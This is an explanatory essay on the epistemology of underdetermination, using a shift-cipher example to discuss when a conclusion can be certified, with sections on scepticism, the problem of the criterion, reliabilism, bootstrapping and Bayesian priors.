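# Certifying a conclusion when several interpretations fit the evidence equally well

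## The problem: every reading passes every check

Evidence underdetermines a conclusion when it is compatible with two or more conflicting interpretations. This is an old problem in epistemology, and it also arises often in statistics, cryptography and learning theory. Someone choosing between such interpretations may well pick the right one, but that leaves open whether they can show it is right and what they should do if they can't.

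In *Cryptography*, Stinson (1995) describes an eavesdropper who intercepts the string WNAJW. The eavesdropper knows that the original was in English and that the sender used a shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The number of places is the key, so the eavesdropper tries all 26. Almost every key gives nonsense, such as VMZIV for a shift of 1, but going back 5 places gives RIVER and going back 22 gives ARENA. One of these two keys is spurious (a wrong key that still produces meaningful text), and the five letters don't show which. Stinson allows the eavesdropper unlimited computing power, but it doesn't help because every key has already been tried. Stinson adds that examples this long are moderately hard to find.

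An *interpretation*, or reading, is a hypothesis about what the evidence means or what produced it. "The sender wrote RIVER and used key 5" is one reading of WNAJW, and "the sender wrote ARENA and used key 22" is another. A reading is *admissible* if it passes every check that the agent drawing the conclusion can run on its evidence. A *verification signal* is information that is more likely to appear if some admissible readings are true than if others are. A second word encrypted with the same key would very probably be one, because the two keys are unlikely to both decrypt it into English. Looking at WNAJW again would not, because the letters are the same whichever word the sender wrote. To *certify* a conclusion is to show that it is true by a procedure that would not pass a false rival. This requires more than a signal. For example, learning that the sender lives beside the Thames might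 favour RIVER a little, but the sender could still have written ARENA.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tracks the remaining possible answers in the same way. It tests whether AI research agents can recover an answer from scattered business records when someone has planted a misleading document among them. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certification on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. *DRNOISE* treats a question as settled only when exactly one answer is compatible with the true facts the agent has seen so far. A record can rule out one supplier without showing which of the others is correct, so refuting one answer takes less evidence than identifying the right one. The full records in each task leave only one answer, but the evidence for WNAJW leaves two.

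### Right, confident, knowing, able to certify

Suppose the eavesdropper settles on RIVER, and the sender did write RIVER. The eavesdropper is then right, because a claim can be true even when nobody is able to find out whether it is. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives the example of a coin that someone flips and never looks at, which may still have landed heads.

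Confidence is a state of mind, and a person can have it without good evidence. In *Certainty*, Moon gives the example of Fred, who is sure that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for it. Conversely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Certainty* (2008), a belief can have the highest possible standing while the person who holds it is unaware of that and feels some doubt.

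Knowing is harder to define. Most epistemologists agree that it takes more than true belief. Someone who is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails, and is right, has made a lucky guess. But knowing doesn't seem to require a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people know that five plus five is ten, although they have never justified it and wouldn't know how to if asked. The philosopher Colin Radford went further and argued that a person can know something while believing it is a guess. His example is a quiz contestant, Albert, who thinks he doesn't know the answers but gives the right year for the death of Elizabeth I and gets most of the other history questions right. Not everyone agrees that Albert knows the answers.

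Whether a procedure certifies RIVER depends on what it would have produced if the sender had written ARENA. An eavesdropper can be right about RIVER, be completely confident of it, and perhaps (on some theories of knowledge) even know it, and still have no procedure that certifies it.

### Why no rule can beat one in *n*

A short proof shows that there is a hard limit on what the eavesdropper can do. Suppose that exactly one of *n* readings is true, and that any given piece of evidence is equally probable under all of them. The eavesdropper uses some rule to choose an answer based on the evidence. The rule can be a formula, an expert's hunch, or a throw of dice, provided that the dice are independent of which reading is true.

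1. Given any particular piece of evidence, the rule leads the agent to name reading 1 with some probability, reading 2 with some probability, and so on. These probabilities add up to at most 1. They add up to less if the agent sometimes declines to answer.
2. Now average over all the evidence that might turn up. Write *q*ᵢ for the overall probability that the agent names reading *i*. The total *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ is still at most 1.
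3. Normally *q*ᵢ would depend on which reading is true, because different truths would tend to produce different evidence. Here they don't, so each *q*ᵢ is one fixed number whatever the truth is.
4. If reading *i* is the true one, the agent is right exactly when it names reading *i*, which happens with probability *q*ᵢ.
5. If all *n* of these numbers were above 1/*n*, their total would be above 1. So at least one is 1/*n* or less, and if that reading is the true one, the agent is right with probability at most 1/*n*.

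An agent that picks among the *n* readings uniformly at random has a 1/*n* chance of being right whichever reading is true, and no agent can do better in the worst case. An agent that always says RIVER has a worst-case chance of zero, because it is wrong whenever the word was ARENA.

Statisticians use much the same reasoning. The worst-case error is at least the average error on a hypothesis drawn at random (Tulsiani 2025, *Information and Coding Theory*). For two equally probable hypotheses, the smallest possible average error is ½(1 − TV) (Balakrishnan and Tong 2020, *Advanced Statistical Theory I*). TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to any one event. When the hypotheses predict the same evidence, TV is 0 and the smallest possible average error is ½, no better than a coin toss. When TV is 0.2, it is 0.4.

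The guaranteed chance of guessing the right reading falls from a half with two candidates to a hundredth with a hundred, but **two admissible readings that predict the same evidence are enough to rule out a certificate**. Suppose the evidence is the same whether the sender wrote RIVER or ARENA. A procedure will then certify RIVER equally often in both cases, so if it must never certify a falsehood, it can never certify RIVER. Allowing occasional errors barely helps, because a procedure that certifies falsely at most one time in twenty can certify truly at most one time in twenty.

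Exact ties are a special case, but even when the readings predict different things, the evidence may not be enough to certify one of them. As *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) explains, any test that has to choose between two hypotheses will err with positive probability unless the evidence possible under one is essentially impossible under the other. (A test that may decline to answer can avoid error only by waiting for evidence that one of the readings excludes.) Near-ties can also be as bad as exact ones when data are limited. *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?* (2025) constructs a case with *n* hypotheses about a source of data in which, given too few samples, no algorithm can pick the one closest to the truth with probability appreciably above 1/*n*. Nor can the algorithm measure how good its choice was. Running it several times and keeping the best answer doesn't help, because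 picking the best answer is the same kind of selection problem.

### Underdetermination

Philosophers of science have argued about such cases for more than a century. The textbook example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* is a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, three and four, or four and two. From the total alone, nobody can guarantee better than a one-in-four chance of naming the right combination. Counting the fruit would settle it, because the four combinations contain nine, eight, seven and six pieces.

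This underdetermination is *transient* because later evidence could decide between the rivals. It would be *permanent* if no possible evidence could. In the standard example of permanent underdetermination, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no observation made inside the universe could show which is true. Theories are rivals only if they conflict. The book chapter *Underdetermination in Science* points out that a theory that gives temperatures in Celsius is hardly a rival to one that gives them in Fahrenheit.

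The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the problem its classic form in 1906. He argued that a hypothesis in physics implies nothing observable by itself. A physicist needs further assumptions to derive a prediction, such as assumptions about the instruments, and if the prediction fails, it follows only that something in the whole group is false. Duhem's example was Newton's optics, which treated light as particles and implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Foucault's experiment indicated the opposite. Duhem replied that this counted against Newton's optics as a whole, and that a determined physicist could have kept the particles and changed something else. Philosophers now call this *holist* underdetermination. Astronomers faced it when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. They kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that there was another planet, which led to the discovery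 of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same approach to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist.

Underdetermination is *contrastive* when more than one theory fits the same evidence. WNAJW is an example. Duhem saw this problem too. Even if an experiment refuted the particle theory outright, he argued, it would not prove that light is a wave. "Is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" he asked. The eavesdropper is better off than the physicist, because there are only 26 keys to try, while no one has a complete list of possible theories of light.

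W. V. O. Quine, an American logician, extended the argument in 1951 from physics to everything people believe. He pictured beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges, so a surprise there can lead to changes almost anywhere inside. Someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none could give up the belief about the houses, decide that this is another street, or even conclude that they are hallucinating. In 1975 he also formulated a contrastive thesis. Roughly, every scientific theory has a rival that makes the same predictions but contradicts it, and the rival is not just a rewording of the original. Johannesson (2022) notes in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* that Quine left open whether this is true.

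Many philosophers doubt that all evidence always underdetermines every theory. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that new instruments and background knowledge keep changing what people can observe, so two theories that are tied today may not stay tied, and anyone who claims a tie has to establish it for the case at hand. Norton (2003) calls the general thesis little more than speculation. These are good objections to the general thesis, but they are little help to an agent who already has two readings and must answer today. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, adds that temporary ties may keep recurring, because scientists have repeatedly accepted one theory when the evidence supported another equally well and nobody had thought of it yet.

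### Prior and likelihood

Making the same predictions is not obviously the same as having the same support. Some creationists hold that God made the earth in 4004 BCE and arranged it to look much older. That account can match every prediction of ordinary geology, and yet, as *Underdetermination in Science* notes, no scientist regards it as equally well confirmed. One way to describe the difference uses two probabilities. The *prior* of a reading is how probable it is before the evidence comes in. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence is if the reading is true. (The word is confusing, since in ordinary English it suggests the probability of the reading itself.)

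RIVER with key 5 always produces WNAJW, and so does ARENA with key 22, so both likelihoods are 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two readings after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. That ratio is 1 here, so seeing WNAJW rules out every other word but doesn't change the odds between these two. An eavesdropper who initially thought RIVER three times as probable as ARENA still does, which now puts RIVER at 75%.

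This can beat the limit of one in two on average, but not in the worst case. If the sender really does favour RIVER by three to one, an eavesdropper who always says RIVER will be right three times in four. When the word is ARENA, the same eavesdropper is always wrong. The value of this strategy therefore depends heavily on the source of the three-to-one odds, which didn't come from the five letters.

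### Five views and what divides them

The sceptic holds that someone who cannot rule out ARENA does not know that the word was RIVER, however probable RIVER is. The externalist answers that knowledge depends on how a belief is connected to the truth, for instance through a reliable process, and that the knower need not be able to demonstrate the connection. Defenders of simplicity and priors think that readings which fit equally well can still deserve different degrees of belief. Other philosophers deny that there is always a hidden fact for the agent to miss, as Quine did about translation between languages. Learning theorists, who study mathematically what an inquirer can learn from data, have found conditions under which the inquirer settles on the truth after finitely many mistakes without ever being able to announce that this has happened.

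Researchers disagree about whether ties between interpretations are real or would disappear with a little more evidence. They also disagree about whether an agent's own checks, such as consistency or reaching the same answer twice, are evidence at all. If these checks are not evidence, it matters what kind of outside signal would be enough. It is also uncertain whether anyone needs a certificate to act, or whether what Descartes called moral certainty is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes moral certainty as sufficient for the conduct of ordinary life, even though the belief may be false.

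## The sceptic's case, and the reply that knowledge needs no certificate

Sextus Empiricus, a physician who probably lived in the second or third century CE, wrote the fullest surviving account of ancient scepticism. His *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* divides philosophers into those who think they have found the truth, those who think nobody can find it, and sceptics, who are still looking. His scepticism is a skill rather than a doctrine. Given an argument for one conclusion, the sceptic finds an equally convincing argument for a conflicting one. Sextus called this balance *equipollence* and said it led him to suspend judgement, neither affirming nor denying either conclusion.

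Many of his examples are conflicts between appearances, such as a tower that looks round from a distance and square from close by. Honey tastes sweet to most people, but bitter to people with jaundice. Sextus grants that honey tastes sweet to him and doubts only whether it is sweet in itself. (He goes by appearances in daily life, which is his answer to the charge that a sceptic could not act.)

When the sceptic can't think of a rival argument, Sextus points out that every theory was unknown before its founder was born, so the opposite theory may also not have been discovered yet. This resembles Kyle Stanford's worry about scientific theories that nobody has thought of yet. But Sextus's argument is a weak reason to suspend judgement in any particular case, because it applies to every theory, however good the evidence is.

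The ancient biographer Diogenes Laërtius credited a philosopher called Agrippa with another group of arguments, which are harder to answer. Suppose an eavesdropper gives a reason for reading WNAJW as RIVER, and the sceptic asks for a reason to believe that reason, and so on. The chain of reasons can go on for ever and never reach a starting point, or it can circle back and use RIVER to support RIVER. It can also stop at an assumption, but then the sceptic may assume the opposite with equal right.

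A bad argument for a claim is not normally a reason to be undecided about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) gives the example of someone who argues that the world will end tomorrow because Nostradamus predicted it. Most people who hear this remain confident that the world won't end tomorrow. To produce a balance, the sceptic needs an equally good argument on the other side, and uses the opposite assumption to provide it. But the two assumptions have to be equally credible, and the assumption that the sender wrote in Martian is less credible than the assumption that the sender wrote in English.

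### The problem of the criterion

The Stoics, a rival school, thought that some impressions are so clear that they guarantee their own truth, and that people can use them to test other beliefs. Sextus objected that the mind has only its impressions and can't compare them with the objects themselves. The mind is like someone who has seen a picture of Socrates but never met him, and so can't tell whether it is a good likeness. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sextus may have misunderstood the Stoics.) In another work, which the University of Athens' *TEXTS* excerpts, he compares judging to weighing. The person is the weigher, the senses and thought are the scales, and the impression is the position in which the scales settle. A shopkeeper can check scales with a known weight, but it is not obvious what could do the same for the senses.

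The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm put the problem in its modern form. *The Problem of the Criterion* (Chisholm, 1982) borrows an image from Descartes, who compared sorting beliefs to sorting a pile of apples before the bad ones spoil the rest. People can sort apples because they already know what a bad apple looks like. To sort beliefs, they need a method that separates the true from the false. But to know that the method is good, they need to see that it picks out true beliefs, which requires already knowing which beliefs are true.

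Chisholm breaks this circle into two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know it? The sceptic holds that each question must be answered before the other, so nobody can answer either. *Methodists* start with a method and accept whatever passes it. John Locke's method was to require that a credible belief derive from sense experience. *Particularists* start with things they are sure they know, such as "this is a hand", and work out a method that fits them. Chisholm is a particularist. He objects that methodists have no reason for choosing their sweeping rule, and that Locke's rule, as David Hume developed it, leaves people knowing little beyond their own present sensations. He quotes the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who said that a traveller may follow a wrong road in good faith, but can easily see the mistake when it ends in a coal pit.

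Chisholm admits that he can't defend this starting point without begging the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* adds that the trouble goes beyond failing to convince opponents. A particularist who gave reasons for the starting beliefs would no longer be starting from them, so they have to go unsupported. The sceptic also starts from an unsupported assumption, that neither question has an independent answer. Chisholm thought that the problem had no solution and that particularism was the best of three bad options because it at least allows progress. Other philosophers have proposed more options, including adjusting beliefs and methods together until they cohere.

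Particularism doesn't help much when interpretations tie. The eavesdropper doesn't know whether the sender wrote RIVER, so that can't be one of the clear cases to start from. But a decoder can try a method on old messages whose contents the sender has confirmed, and learn how often it works without first assuming that it does, so ciphers don't really produce Chisholm's circle. The circle is a much worse problem for methods that people have to use in every check.

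### Trusting the senses to test the senses

Suppose you look out of the kitchen window and believe there is a goldfinch outside. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could find out whether beliefs like this are usually true. A friend could look too, but would also be relying on eyesight. A camera could record the scene, but someone would have to look at the photograph. Arguing that the senses are reliable because people use them to make successful predictions also relies on the senses, since people find out whether a prediction came true by looking. Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises that come from that source. He thinks perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are plausibly all basic, although he doesn't claim to have proved it.

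This differs from ordinary circular argument, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. Suppose someone argues that perception is reliable from a list of a thousand perceptual beliefs, each marked true or false, of which 97% are true. "Perception is reliable" is not on the list, but whoever marked the beliefs relied on perception to check each one. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*.

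Alston also argues that this circularity does less harm than one might expect. If a person is justified in believing what they seem to see unless they have a reason not to, they don't first need to believe that perception is reliable. Each entry on the list can therefore be justified, and so can the conclusion they draw from it. The argument won't persuade someone who seriously doubts their senses, because that person won't accept the entries. It also can't provide what Alston calls full reflective assurance, in which a person shows that they are justified in a belief, then in every premise they used to show it, and so on until no question is left. Someone who tries this with perception soon has to use "I am justified in believing that perception is reliable" as a premise, which is what they set out to show.

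A certificate for perception would have to provide something close to full reflective assurance, and Alston's later work shows that a track-record argument falls short of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his remark that the same can be said of crystal balls. If crystal-gazing is reliable, a crystal-gazer can use its track record to show that it is. So the argument doesn't separate sources that deserve trust from sources that don't.

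Some philosophers reply that the sceptic's standard must be wrong if nothing meets it. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that if this kind of circularity were always a fault, nobody could give a good argument that anything is reliable, even a car. This is a good reason to think circular arguments can sometimes justify a belief, but it doesn't show that we can use them to distinguish good sources from bad ones.

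### Does equal evidence rule out knowledge?

Many modern sceptics argue from the *underdetermination principle*. According to this principle, if a person's evidence doesn't favour a claim over some conflicting rival, the person isn't justified in believing the claim and so doesn't know it. The sceptic then describes a rival in which everything would look the same, such as a perfect dream, and concludes that nobody knows they have hands.

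The principle seems right about WNAJW. Someone who has only the five letters, and no idea what the sender might be writing about, shouldn't believe the word was RIVER. Whether the principle is too demanding elsewhere depends on what "favour" means. In Fred Dretske's 1970 example, a zoo visitor sees a striped animal in the zebra pen. The visitor would ordinarily say they know it is a zebra, but it could be a mule that the keepers have cleverly painted.

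If evidence favours a claim only when it excludes every rival, the visitor doesn't know, and hardly anyone knows anything about the world. If the evidence need only be more probable given the claim than given the rival, the visitor still doesn't know, because a well-painted mule would look just as striped. This version is also too strict, since someone can invent a rival to almost any claim that predicts the same evidence. The most plausible version counts all the visitor's evidence, including the fact that zoos rarely paint mules. The visitor can then know, but only by relying on a belief about zoos that the stripes don't support.

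Seeing the stripes should make the visitor slightly less confident that the animal is not a painted mule. Suppose that before looking, the visitor gives a 90% chance to a zebra, 1% to a painted mule and 9% to some animal without stripes. Seeing stripes rules out the last group, so the chance of a zebra rises to 90/91, or about 98.9%. But the chance that the animal is *not* a painted mule falls from 99% to 98.9%. Wright (2012), in *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement*, describes the general effect, in which evidence can make the premises of a valid argument more probable while making its conclusion less so. "It's a zebra, so it isn't a painted mule" is a valid argument, but looking at the animal doesn't support its conclusion, so the visitor has to be confident of that conclusion already.

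The underdetermination principle is not absurd, but the sceptical conclusion follows only if background beliefs can't be used to choose between the interpretations, or if the sceptic can show that those beliefs also support each one equally. Defenders of simplicity and priors need to settle whether background beliefs can legitimately break a tie, but externalists try to answer the sceptic without resolving that question.

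### Knowledge without a certificate

Externalism is the view that people can know things without being able to show that they do. Its simplest form is *reliabilism*, which the American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The person doesn't have to know that the process is reliable, or even what it is. Goldman added that the belief isn't justified if the person ignores another reliable process, such as weighing contrary evidence, that would have changed their mind.

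In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan describes Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who has dinner at a white friend's home. The friend's father is polite and generous, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs, and can't work out which of his actions gave her that idea. Suppose he is racist, and Nour is very good at picking up on racism. A reliabilist can say that she knows he is racist, while someone who requires her to produce her grounds has to say that she doesn't. Many people will find the second verdict harder to accept.

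A more general argument also supports externalism. Suppose that seeing a tree can't justify believing in the tree unless you are also justified in believing that your eyesight is reliable. Alston points out that, by the same reasoning, seeing the tree and justifiably trusting your eyesight wouldn't be enough either. You would also have to be justified in believing that this combination leads to truth, and so on without end. At some point a condition has to justify a belief simply by being met, and Alston asks why that shouldn't happen at the first step.

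Robert Nozick proposed a different external condition in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He held that a person knows something only if their belief *tracks* the truth, meaning that, using the same method, they wouldn't believe it if it were false and would still believe it if it were true and circumstances were slightly different. Holding the method fixed allows a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well to know that he is, even if her family would have lied to her had he been ill. In that case she would have relied on their word instead of her own eyes.

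The tracking account supports half of the sceptic's case. If you were in a perfect dream, you would still believe that you weren't, so you don't know that you aren't. But if you had no hands, you would normally notice, so you can know that you have them. Nozick accepted both results, which meant rejecting *closure*, the principle that someone who knows one thing and deduces another from it also knows the second. Many philosophers find rejecting closure unacceptable.

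Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that a person can know something without knowing that they know it. The opposite view is called the KK principle. Imagine a man judging the height of a distant tree by eye. The tree is 600 inches tall, but he can't distinguish heights an inch apart. He knows this about himself and draws every conclusion that follows from what he knows.

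1. He knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
3. He also knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, he wouldn't know that it was not 0 inches tall.
4. He concludes that it is not 1 inch tall, and now knows this too.
5. He repeats the reasoning an inch at a time until he "knows" that the tree is not 600 inches tall.

But the tree is 600 inches tall, and nobody can know something false. Williamson blames the KK principle. He explains that knowledge requires a margin for error, meaning that a person knows something only if it would also be true in cases very similar to their own. If the margin is 10 inches, the man knows that the tree is over 500 inches tall only if it is over 510, and he knows that he knows only if it is over 520. If the tree is 515 inches tall, he can know that it is over 500 but can't know that he knows. Defenders of the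 KK principle can instead deny that he knows his own limits so precisely, or that he still has knowledge after hundreds of steps of deduction.

Chisholm also denies that knowing something requires knowing that you know it, and quotes Spinoza in support. Sankey's *Relativism, Particularism and Reflective Equilibrium* combines Chisholm's particularism with reliabilism. If Chisholm and Sankey are right, the sceptic can't infer that you don't know something from the fact that you can't show that you know it.

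### Two decoders

Suppose two decoders, Ruth and Peter, are decoding WNAJW. Both see that it could be RIVER or ARENA, and they are equally sure that it is RIVER. They are right. Ruth has worked on this sender's messages for years, and RIVER feels like something the sender would write, though she can't say why. The sender is in fact a river pilot, and when a message could mean two things, Ruth's feeling is right 95% of the time. Peter tried the keys in order, starting from 0, and chose the first English word he found.

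Reliabilism easily separates Ruth's belief from Peter's. Ruth's comes from a process that works well on this sender's messages, so she may know that the word was RIVER. Peter was lucky with the key. He came to RIVER at 5 and would not have reached ARENA until 22, but if the sender had used any key from 9 to 25, he would have come to ARENA first, so his method gives RIVER correctly for only 9 of the 26 keys.

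What counts as Ruth's process is less clear. This is a standard difficulty for reliabilism, called the *generality problem*. Both "reading this pilot's messages by feel" and "reading short messages by feel" describe what she did. The first is 95% reliable on ambiguous messages, but the second could be much less reliable, since Ruth might do badly with messages from a concert organiser. Reliabilism needs some way of choosing between the two descriptions.

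Nozick requires that a person wouldn't believe the word was RIVER if it weren't. Surprisingly, Ruth can fail this condition while Peter meets it. Suppose that if the pilot hadn't written RIVER, the word would have been ARENA, with the same key. The coded text would then have been FWJSF, which also decodes to both words. Peter would have correctly settled on ARENA because he came to it first, while Ruth would have wrongly felt that it was RIVER. Peter fails Nozick's other condition if the key could easily have been 9 or higher, because he would then have missed RIVER even though it was the right word. If the pilot would instead have written some unrelated word, neither of them would have read it as RIVER, so both meet the first condition and Ruth does better overall. Williamson's margin for error also depends on how easily the pilot might have been writing about an arena.

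None of these theories gives Ruth a certificate, because she would have had the same five letters and the same feeling if the pilot had written ARENA with key 22. She also can't find out how reliable she is by examining her confidence, since Peter is just as confident.

### The driver and the fuel gauge

If Ruth can know things by a method she has never tested, it seems she could also use that method to show that it works. Jonathan Vogel made this into an objection to reliabilism in 2000. His example is a driver, Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is in fact reliable, although she has no reason to think so. One day she sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she infers that the gauge was right this time. She does the same every day, whatever the gauge reads. After many days she has a perfect record of the gauge being right, and she concludes that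 it is reliable.

Under simple reliabilism, every step is acceptable. Her eyesight is reliable, so her belief about the gauge's reading is justified. The gauge is reliable, so her belief about the level in the tank is justified. The rest is deduction and induction. But she has never looked in the tank or used a dipstick. If the gauge had been wrong every day, she would have compiled the same perfect record, so the record does not verify that the gauge is accurate. Philosophers call her procedure *bootstrapping*.

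Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, gives a case in which the same problem arises without Roxanne generalising from a record. She knows from the start that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. After a single glance, she can deduce that the gauge was right today, and therefore that it is always right.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory that allows *basic knowledge*, by which he meant knowledge from a source that the person doesn't yet know to be reliable. Such theories make it too easy to learn that the source is reliable. The obvious remedy is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this leads back to the problem of the criterion. They could learn that the source is reliable only from another source, which they would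 first have to know was reliable, and they would eventually run out of sources. Theories based on coherence let people gain knowledge from a source and knowledge of its reliability together, but this doesn't help either, since Roxanne can go through the same steps.

James Van Cleve concluded that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, which suggests that we should accept bootstrapping. Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds recent attempts to do so unconvincing. Barnett argues that Roxanne goes wrong earlier, when she trusts the gauge about the tank, because it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about anything. This fits the example well, because most people would want some reason to trust an unfamiliar gauge, but it is harder to apply to eyesight or memory. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, objects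 that people who deny basic knowledge over-intellectualise knowledge. A small child can surely know that there is a dog in the room without having any view on whether vision is reliable.

According to Titelbaum's summary, Crispin Wright holds that Roxanne needs evidence that the gauge is reliable, but that everyone is entitled to trust a few fundamental sources, such as perception, without such evidence. This view blocks her reasoning without leading to scepticism. But the entitlement is not evidence that perception is reliable, and it gives a sceptic no reason to change their mind.

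### Investigations that can only come out well

The most precise account of what is wrong with Roxanne's procedure starts from an old idea: an investigation that couldn't have counted against a claim can't support it either. Titelbaum calls the offending cases *no-lose investigations*. An investigation of some claim is no-lose if three things are true beforehand:

1. The person is not yet justified in believing the claim.
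2. They know that, at a particular later time, they will not be justified in believing that it is false.
3. They know that if the claim is true, they will by then be justified in believing it.

He proposes that no correct theory of justification allows such investigations, apart from some odd cases that involve memory loss or claims whose truth depends on context. In his example, a king has heard a rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man, and orders him to tell stories of his conquests. Giacomo will tell true stories if the rumour is true and invent convincing ones if it is false, so the king will hear much the same thing either way. Giacomo is in fact a ladies' man and tells the truth all evening, but it would be absurd for the king to treat the stories as confirmation of the rumour.

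Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and rejected it. He pointed out that the process by which you come to believe that you are conscious could never lead you to believe that you aren't, yet it seems respectable. Titelbaum replies that you are justified in believing that you are conscious whenever you can know anything at all, so the definition's first condition is never met. He also explains why the definition mentions a particular time. Suppose someone checks the whole numbers one by one for a number with a certain property. They will eventually find one if it exists, but they can never establish by this search that none does. The search can only come out favourably, but nothing is wrong with it. It isn't no-lose, because the searcher doesn't know of any date by which a number with the property would have turned up if there were one.

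The ban on no-lose investigations is awkward for externalists. If Roxanne understands reliabilism, she can work out in advance that her procedure will justify trusting the gauge if it is reliable, and will provide no evidence against it if it isn't. One can avoid this result by denying that anyone is ever justified, by rejecting closure as Nozick did, or by granting free entitlements as Wright does. Another option is to hold that people who lack justification can always tell that they lack it. Roxanne could then notice at the end that she was not justified in trusting the gauge. Since she knows she would have been justified had it been reliable, she could conclude that it is unreliable, so the investigation could have counted against the gauge. But externalists generally deny that people can always tell. Titelbaum concludes that anyone who wants to avoid both scepticism and no-lose investigations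 must give up either closure or externalism, although he argues only informally that there is no other way out.

An externalist could accept this and give up closure, or could tolerate a few no-lose investigations. Neither choice would provide a certificate. Avoiding a no-lose investigation doesn't provide one either, because a test that could have come out badly may still pass many false claims.

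The sceptic and the externalist can therefore both be largely right. The sceptic has established that people who try to certify their basic sources of belief, such as perception and memory, end up relying on those same sources. Gauges and ciphers are different, because a dipstick or a word from the sender can provide a separate check. The externalist has established that people may know things without a certificate if their methods are reliable. Ruth may well know that the word was RIVER, but a colleague who has only WNAJW and the two decoders' confidence can't tell whether to trust her or Peter when they disagree, about this message or the next.

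## The view that simplicity and prior probability can decide

A colleague who has only the five letters can't choose between Ruth and Peter, but people usually know more. The colleague may know that the sender is a river pilot, and river pilots probably write "river" more often than "arena". Defenders of simplicity and priors hold that considerations like this can make one reading more credible than another, even when both fit the evidence perfectly.

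### Equal likelihoods leave the odds alone

Suppose the colleague knows that the word was either RIVER or ARENA and, before seeing the coded text, gives RIVER a probability of 0.9 and ARENA 0.1. If the sender picks one of the 26 keys at random, each word produces WNAJW with probability 1/26. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reading after the evidence is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the total probability of the evidence:

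P(RIVER | WNAJW) = (0.9 × 1/26) ÷ (0.9 × 1/26 + 0.1 × 1/26) = 0.9

The 1/26 cancels, and it would cancel whatever its value. The general rule, that only the ratio of the likelihoods can change the odds, comes from dividing Bayes' rule for one reading, *A*, by Bayes' rule for another, *B*. The total probability of the evidence *E* drops out:

P(*A* | *E*) / P(*B* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)]

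If two interpretations make the evidence equally likely, prior odds of nine to one stay at nine to one. Norton (2003) argues in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* that if two theories have the same observational consequences, no observation can shift belief from one to the other, so the prior alone determines their relative probability.

If the prior of 0.9 is accurate, the colleague has good reason to be confident, since always answering RIVER would be right for about 900 in a thousand ambiguous messages like this one. But that rule would also accept RIVER in the other hundred or so, where it is wrong, so the rule doesn't certify anything. A prior of 0.999 would make these errors rarer, but the rule still wouldn't certify the answer.

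A single clue can outweigh a high prior. One that is ten times as probable under ARENA as under RIVER would lower the probability of RIVER from 90% to about 47%.

### Priors that rest on evidence

Much depends on where the 0.9 came from. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes a "Bayesian establishment view" on which rationality requires people to have coherent probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, but puts no constraint on their starting prior. On that view, someone who began by giving RIVER 0.1 has made no mistake. Anyone who thinks priors can settle which reading to believe needs to show that some priors are better founded than others.

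A prior is easiest to justify when it records earlier evidence. If the pilot's old messages contain "river" nine times as often as "arena", the prior of 0.9 for "river" is an ordinary estimate from data. Claude Shannon used the statistics of English in a similar way in his mathematics of codes. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that scientific theories can also get support from evidence they don't themselves predict. Suppose a general theory implies both a narrower theory and a separate claim that experiments strongly support. Those experiments give the narrower theory some support too, but they don't support a rival that makes the same predictions and doesn't follow from the general theory.

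Laudan and Leplin also noticed that the evidence for a claim can differ from what the claim implies. Seeing a black crow supports the claim that the next crow will be black, although neither implies the other. A hypothesis can also imply something that doesn't support it. The hypothesis that regular scripture reading brings on puberty in boys implies that a particular boy who regularly reads scripture will reach puberty. He does, but this doesn't support the hypothesis, because every sensible rival implies it too.

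The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common reply, which is to compare whole systems of belief instead of single theories. The general theory then belongs to one of the systems, and two complete systems might still tie. But Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, points out that it is much easier to construct a rival that fits the existing data than one that shares all of a theory's observational consequences. He sees no reason to think that a rival that merely fits the existing data has equally good support.

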